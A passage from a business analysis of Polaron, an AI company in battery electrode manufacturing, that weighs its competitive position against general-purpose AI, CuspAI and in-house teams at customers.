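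General-purpose AI therefore threatens Polaron's image analysis first. Recommending process settings is harder to copy because it depends on electrodes made under controlled conditions and on experience of which recommendations work on a production line. Polaron can gain that experience across customers even if it never shares their data.

### The case for and against a small specialist

A company of Polaron's size does not need to beat CuspAI. Discovery companies will create work for Polaron if they succeed, because every new cathode compound needs its own slurry, drying schedule and roller pressure. Some known compounds, such as LMFP, still need this work too. Polaron also needs far less money than a company with its own laboratories, and it can be useful before a new substance reaches the market. A battery maker might pay for the software to save a few months of testing, even if it never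 delivers a 10% gain in energy density.

A narrow focus also helps in practice. Segmenting a cathode means dealing with back walls, broken binder films and changes of microscope. A team that sees these problems every week should get better at handling them, and a large AI company is unlikely to give them the same attention.

The risk is that Polaron's customers can manage without it. Large carmakers and battery makers employ their own specialists, own the data and can afford several AI tools at once. POSCO's researchers have already built their own design loop. If Polaron proves that micrographs are worth analysing, some customers may bring the work in-house and microscope suppliers may add similar features, which would leave Polaron defending a small market with limited funds.

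Pooling data across customers would give Polaron an advantage that no single manufacturer could copy. CuspAI's partners have agreed to something similar, but they are looking for materials that do not exist yet, whereas Polaron would be asking competitors to share information about the products they sell today.
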